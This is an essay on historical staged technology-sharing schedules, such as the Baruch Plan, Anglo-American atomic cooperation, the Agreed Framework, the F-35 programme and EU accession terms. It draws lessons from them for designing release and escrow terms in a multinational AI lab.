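In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy that would work in stages, each creating the confidence needed for the next. A 1972 study for the U.S. House of Representatives traces how this idea became American policy. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal drafted a plan for an international authority that would own the dangerous parts of the industry, from uranium mines to plants that made bomb material. The board left the transition almost entirely out of its first draft because it thought a schedule would suggest distrust of other countries. It added one only when a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, insisted.

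The committee had two main reasons for sharing in stages. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept a large army. Acheson wanted the early stages to show whether other countries were keeping to the plan before the United States gave up more.

The final text, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, divided American knowledge into blocks. The UN's negotiators would receive enough theory to understand the proposals. The new authority would receive practical information on each activity when it was ready to take that activity over, starting with uranium. Information on weapons research could come last. The consultants expected secrecy to matter less and less during the transition. American security would rest on bombs, plants and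 stockpiles, which would stay on American soil until late in the process. The consultants also warned that releasing information too cautiously might prevent the authority from getting started.

Bernard Baruch presented the official American version to the UN in June 1946. According to Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its know-how once a control system was working and punishments for violators were in place. Baruch wanted the treaty to set the stages, or a way of moving between them, but he gave no dates.

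The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, objected that the plan would preserve an American monopoly. In the record of the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), he complained that it postponed the ban on atomic weapons indefinitely by making it depend on first building a broad control system. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons at once and work out the controls afterwards. Each side wanted the other to begin by taking the step that was harder to reverse. Soviet negotiators also asked what guaranteed that the United States would ever destroy its bombs, and the Americans never gave a more precise answer than "when the safeguards worked".

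The Baruch Plan's missing dates gave the Soviet Union a good argument against it, but probably did not decide the outcome. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, based on Stalin's papers, notes that he had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report that Baruch's team preferred no agreement to a weaker one, because it expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades.

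The American belief in a long lead was mistaken. General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, estimated that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, while Bush and the chemist James Conant estimated three or four. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy helped Groves's estimate prevail, because he could dismiss critics as uninformed and Truman relied on him. A joint lab's host could make the same error. The officials who guard its newest methods would also advise on how long its lead will last, and they would have a professional interest in keeping control.

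### Britain's twelve years outside

Britain had a much stronger claim to American atomic information than the Soviet Union did. British scientists joined the Manhattan Project under an agreement that Churchill and Roosevelt signed at Quebec in 1943. Under a second understanding, reached at Hyde Park in 1944, full collaboration would continue after the war unless both governments agreed to end it. In November 1945 Truman, the British prime minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation".

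None of these documents said what cooperation had to include or when Britain would receive it. By the spring of 1946 the governments were arguing over what "full and effective" cooperation meant. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, Acheson (1946) had to explain the dispute to Truman, who had signed the commitment. According to a history in U.S. State Department records, the British complained that cooperation was neither full nor effective. The Americans replied that sharing more with Britain could damage the UN talks. Attlee told Truman he was surprised that the United States would neither sign a new agreement nor honour the earlier ones, according to the newspaper report *Control of Atomic Weapons* (Papers Past).

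The bill that Senator Brien McMahon introduced originally offered some exchange of scientific information, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. When Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, it barred sharing "restricted data", both military and civilian, with any foreign country. Most members of Congress had never heard of the Quebec agreement, because the wartime governments had kept it secret. In 1947 the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, complained that Washington had not observed the wartime arrangements, and an American diplomat replied that the law now prohibited a full exchange, according to a telegram published by the U.S. State Department (1947).

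The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. It might have done so even without the cut-off, because it also wanted status and doubted American protection. But Britain had suspended its own programme during the war to join the American one, and it now had to rebuild alone much of what it had helped to create. In January 1948 it gave up its wartime right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb, and let the Americans take most of the available uranium, in return for a limited exchange of information.

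Full cooperation returned in July 1958. The amended American law let the United States share weapons information only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own weapons, and Britain qualified because it had built bombs without American help. Under the new agreement, the two countries exchange classified information to improve each other's weapon design and manufacture, according to the journal Disarmament Diplomacy.

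The twelve-year break did not end the alliance, and the United States later formed closer ties with Britain. Nonproarchive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) reports that the two governments were amending the 1958 agreement to last indefinitely instead of being renewed every ten years, though it also finds that cooperation fluctuated. British leaders still remembered the break in December 1962, when the United States cancelled Skybolt, a missile that Britain had planned to buy after giving up its own. At the talks that followed, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan reminded President Kennedy that many people thought Britain had been treated harshly after the war, according to a transcript from the National Security Archive (1962). Kennedy agreed to supply Polaris missiles instead.

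The danger for members of a joint AI lab is that their access may depend on a host legislature that never approved the vesting schedule. The legislature could pass a law that overrides the host government's promise, even if no one in that government intended to cheat when making it.

### Reactors for North Korea

The Agreed Framework of October 1994 is the closest of these cases to vesting by verified compliance. North Korea agreed to freeze reactors that could produce plutonium for bombs. In return, the United States would arrange for two power reactors less suited to making weapons, and for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished. The United States, South Korea and Japan set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) in 1995 to build the reactors and deliver the oil.

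Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework* and a delivery schedule published by the US Information Agency (USIA, 1995) show how the parties divided the exchange into stages. Inspectors came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

| Stage | What North Korea had to do | What it would receive |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Freeze its existing reactors and related plants | Fuel oil |
| Supply contract signed | Let inspectors resume visits to sites outside the freeze | Construction of the new reactors |
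| Significant part of the project built | Comply fully with its inspection agreement | The key nuclear components |
| First reactor finished | Finish sending its used fuel abroad | A working reactor |

An American fact sheet reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1996) said that the Framework "does not rely on trust" because inspectors could verify every step. That was true of North Korea's side of the bargain, but North Korea had no similar assurance about the American side. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* explains that Congress had to approve the money for oil every year and could block the nuclear cooperation agreement that some reactor parts required. It also describes Congress as highly sceptical of the arrangement.

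The target for finishing the reactors was 2003, but KEDO poured the first concrete only in August 2002. In October 2002 American officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. KEDO stopped its oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. KEDO never delivered the key reactor components, and North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

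Staging under the 1994 Agreed Framework protected the side holding the technology, since North Korea never received a reactor, and the freeze on North Korea's plutonium plants lasted eight years. But the Framework left used fuel containing plutonium in the country until late in the schedule, and North Korea could extract that plutonium within months of the breakdown. Because both sides were holding something back, each could retaliate quickly.

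The inspection stage also required North Korea to reveal information it could not take back. To comply fully, it had to let the IAEA establish how much plutonium it had made, while the United States could still refuse to send the components afterwards. The IAEA expected this work to take several years, so the United States wanted it to start early, but North Korea wanted to wait until construction was further along. A member of an AI lab would face a milder form of this problem if it had to open its military computing centres to inspectors before a release, because the inspectors would keep what they had learned even if the host then decided not to release anything.

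### Access to the F-35

Nine countries paid to develop the F-35 fighter. The United States led the work and kept the most sensitive technology. Britain, the largest foreign contributor, put in about $2 billion.

By early 2006 Britain feared it would need American permission to maintain or modify its own aircraft. Lord Drayson, the minister responsible for buying equipment, told a US Senate committee in March that Britain would not buy the aircraft without the technology it needed. In May, President Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain the aircraft independently, and in December Drayson signed the agreement on the next phase.

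The threat was credible because Britain had not yet committed to buying the aircraft, and the programme's finances partly depended on British purchases. Even so, the promise had limits, and American officials told Reuters in 2009 that no partner would receive the software's source code. The United States set up a facility in Florida to reprogram partners' aircraft, and Britain shares a laboratory there with Australia.

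Turkey joined the F-35 project in 2002, planned to buy 100 aircraft and had factories that made more than 900 of the parts. It also ordered an S-400 air-defence system from Russia, which the Americans feared would gather data on how to detect the F-35. Despite repeated American warnings, the first S-400 parts arrived in July 2019, and within a week the White House announced that Turkey could no longer take part. Turkey had formally accepted its first aircraft the year before, but the United States had kept them on its own territory while Turkish pilots trained, so Turkey could not take possession of aircraft it owned. Danone had a similar experience with Wahaha, where its formal majority gave it little power over the partner in control.

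The forfeiture kept the technology safe but failed to deter Turkey, which valued the Russian system, or its freedom to choose one, more than the aircraft it stood to lose. It was also expensive for the holder of the technology, as the Pentagon estimated that finding other suppliers for the Turkish parts would cost $500–600 million. The remaining partners stayed in the project, so expelling one member for a breach that the others could see did not cause a general loss of confidence. Turkey put more effort into its own fighter, which first flew in 2024.

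### Farm payments and free movement in the EU

Ten countries joined the European Union in May 2004. Their accession treaty gave them votes, commissioners and access to the EU's courts from the first day, but phased in two benefits that mattered a great deal to their citizens.

Direct payments to farmers started at 25% of the level in the existing members and reached 100% only in 2013. Governments could top up the payments by as much as 30 percentage points, mostly from their own budgets.

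| Year | EU payment, as a share of the full rate | With the maximum top-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 25% | 55% |
| 2006 | 35% | 65% |
| 2008 | 50% | 80% |
| 2010 | 70% | 100% |
| 2013 | 100% | 100% |

Over the schedule, a farmer in a new member country missed the equivalent of 4.2 years of full EU payments, or 1.8 years if the country's government always paid the maximum top-up. The existing members argued that the payments compensated their own farmers for earlier price cuts that farmers in the new countries had not suffered.

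The existing EU members could restrict workers from eight of the new member countries for up to seven years. They could impose restrictions for two years, extend them by three, and add two more if their labour markets faced serious disturbance. Britain, Ireland and Sweden opened their labour markets at once, while Germany and Austria kept restrictions for the full seven years.

The EU kept to both schedules. Payments reached the full rate in 2013, and the last restrictions on workers from the 2004 entrants ended on 1 May 2011. Because the payment formula depended on past yields, Baltic farmers still received far less per hectare than the EU average, and they protested about it for years.

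The delay caused resentment. Politicians and farmers in the new countries complained of second-class membership, and in Poland's first European election, in June 2004, two parties hostile to the terms of entry won more than a quarter of the vote, though both also disliked the EU for other reasons. But 77% of Polish voters had already approved membership with the schedule attached, and none of the ten countries has left. Early release can also cause political trouble for the side that grants it. Britain, the one member that has left, had opened its labour market on the first day, and migration was a central issue in its 2016 referendum.

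Bulgaria and Romania, which joined the EU in 2007, come close to a controlled comparison because the same partners had a fixed deadline for opening their labour markets to them but none for admitting them to the Schengen area, where travellers cross borders without passport checks. Bulgarian and Romanian workers faced the same seven-year limit, and the last restrictions ended on time in January 2014. Schengen entry needed a unanimous vote of the governments. EU evaluators found in 2011 that both countries met the technical conditions, but other governments blocked them, citing corruption and later illegal migration. Checks at their land borders ended only in January 2025.

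### Restricted AI models in 2026

No schedule governed the decision that cut off European users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026. The American order was based on nationality, so the users' conduct had not caused the cut-off and could not have ended it. The government restored access for selected organisations first, which left the others wondering how it had made the selection.

The loss lasted 18 days, so it did those users little lasting harm. Its effect on trust is harder to judge. Some researchers have drawn the same conclusion as Attlee's government, that a country needs some capacity of its own. They have advised keeping lawfully obtained open weights, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey have proposed that a small group of countries develop models together. Only government decisions to spend money on such capacity would show that the episode had changed state policy.

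### Whether control itself lowers cooperation

Lilienthal's consultants feared that a schedule would show distrust and so create it. The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested a version of this idea in the laboratory in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They gave one player, the agent, 120 points. The agent could give any number of them to a second player, the principal, who received twice that number. The principal first decided whether to require a small minimum or leave the choice open.

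| Minimum the principal could impose | Average gift when the principal left the choice open | Average gift when the principal imposed the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25 | 12 |
| 10 points | 23 | 18 |
| 20 points | 17 | 25 |

Weak control stopped the most selfish agents from giving nothing, but it backfired because many others gave less than they would have without it. Strong control worked because the minimum itself was high. Agents also gave more when the experimenters set a minimum of 10 for everyone than when the principal chose that minimum.

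Later experiments found a smaller effect. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the low and medium treatments four times with 476 participants and again found that control discouraged some agents, but usually not enough to outweigh the gain from the minimum. Schnedler and Vadovic (2011), in *Legitimacy of Control*, found that agents resented control less when it did not single them out or when it protected something that already belonged to the principal. Riener and Wiederhold (2016), in *Team Building and Hidden Costs of Control*, first had some pairs work together on a coordination task. These agents gave more overall, but cut their effort by more than other agents did when the principal controlled them.

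Fehr and List (2004) ran a trust game with chief executives and students in which the player who sent money could threaten to fine the other for returning too little. The other player returned the most when the sender could have threatened a fine but chose not to. A forfeiture clause that the lab rarely mentions might therefore work better than one that its officials raise at every meeting.

The participants were mostly students playing anonymously for small sums, and the control they faced was a required minimum payment, whereas vesting withholds a reward. Ministries also have lawyers who expect such clauses in any agreement. The findings still fit the cases in two ways. Britain, which had worked beside the Americans, resented exclusion more than a country without that history would have. The EU's schedule followed a general rule that the new members had signed, so no single government decided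 each year whether they deserved more.

### What separated the schedules that held

The table compares the schedules by what had to happen before the next release.

| Case | What the next release needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| American atomic information, 1946 | Agreement that safeguards were working | The plan failed and the Soviet Union built its own bomb |
| British access, 1946 | Continued American consent | Congress stopped it for 12 years |
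| North Korean reactors | Inspections, and yearly approval by Congress of money for oil | The key parts never arrived |
| British access to the F-35 | American approval | Britain got most of what it wanted after threatening not to buy |
| Turkish access to the F-35 | American approval | The United States expelled Turkey after a breach |
| EU farm payments and free movement | The passing of a date | The EU kept to the schedule |
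| Schengen for Bulgaria and Romania | A unanimous vote | A delay of over 13 years after they met the conditions |
| Mythos 5 in Europe | American permission | Cut off after 10 days, restored 18 days later |

Releases happened on time when they went ahead automatically unless the holder stopped them, but tended to stall when the holder had to initiate them. A government that wants to delay can usually find a reason to do nothing, but breaking a treaty obligation with a fixed date requires an open decision that others can challenge.

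This is partly because the EU had an easier task. Farm money and work permits are much safer to share than weapons, and the richer members gained from having new markets and neighbours. A treaty deadline would probably not have made the United States give Stalin bomb designs. The nature of the benefit is not a complete explanation, though, because Schengen access was delayed even though opening a border is also far less dangerous than sharing a weapon.

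Bargaining power also mattered. Britain regained atomic cooperation after it had built a bomb, and obtained promises on the F-35 while it could still refuse to buy. Turkey had less bargaining power because it had already paid and had no aircraft at home. A member of a joint lab would therefore have the most bargaining power before its main payment, and could settle the terms for later releases then.

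### Four safeguards

Fixed dates have the best record, but they work only for things that the holder already has or can easily provide. KEDO's 2003 target could not keep its building project on schedule. A lab could promise to release a finished model's weights on a given day, but a promise to release a model it has not yet trained would be only a forecast. Dates also protect against delay better than against withdrawal. The European users of Mythos 5 lost access they already had, so a start date would not have helped them.

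A neutral body could certify that members had met their conditions, and three cases involved some version of this. The UN commission wanted the power to decide when each stage of atomic control was complete. It approved its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, which shows why Moscow would not have considered it neutral. In North Korea, the IAEA was technically competent, but it had clashed with the government over earlier inspections, and its certificate could not make Congress approve anything. The EU's evaluators cleared Bulgaria and Romania, but member governments ignored their findings. A certifier would help a joint lab only if its finding triggered the release and the members waiting for access had a say in choosing its inspectors.

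The experiments suggest that equal terms reduce resentment, but equal treatment does not always seem fair. The Atomic Energy Act treated all foreign countries the same, which offended Britain because it had contributed far more than the others. The EU imposed the same schedule for farm payments on all ten new members, so none could complain of losing out to another new member, though all of them compared themselves with France. In the F-35 project, the United States refused to share the source code with anyone, which was probably easier for Britain to accept than being singled out. For the founders of a joint lab, fair terms would mean the same schedule for the same contribution, but these terms would not restrain the host.

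None of the six cases included automatic release if the holder defaulted. Software companies use such an arrangement, called escrow. A supplier deposits its source code with an independent agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops providing support. A lab could deposit encrypted copies of its weights outside the host state and divide the key among several members, who would release the key if the host missed a date. The host would then need the others' agreement to stop a release, much as the EU's old members would have had to change the law with the new members voting. MacAskill's kill switches would punish a host by destroying the project's computing power, whereas escrow would give the other members what the host had promised.

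Escrow would work for weights and written methods, but there would be more copies to guard. It would not cover the chips in the host's data centres or the experience of the lab's engineers. Lilienthal's consultants considered this kind of experience a large part of the American nuclear lead in 1946.

The harder problem is defining a default. When the Agreed Framework collapsed, the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea accused the United States of being years late with the reactors. Even with an automatic rule, someone would have had to decide whose breach counted. The lab could avoid this by using triggers that need no judgement, such as a missed date or a set number of days without hosted access. But a badly set trigger could still do harm. A rule that released the weights after ten days without service would have taken effect in June 2026, over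 a dispute that ended eight days later, and the release could not have been undone.
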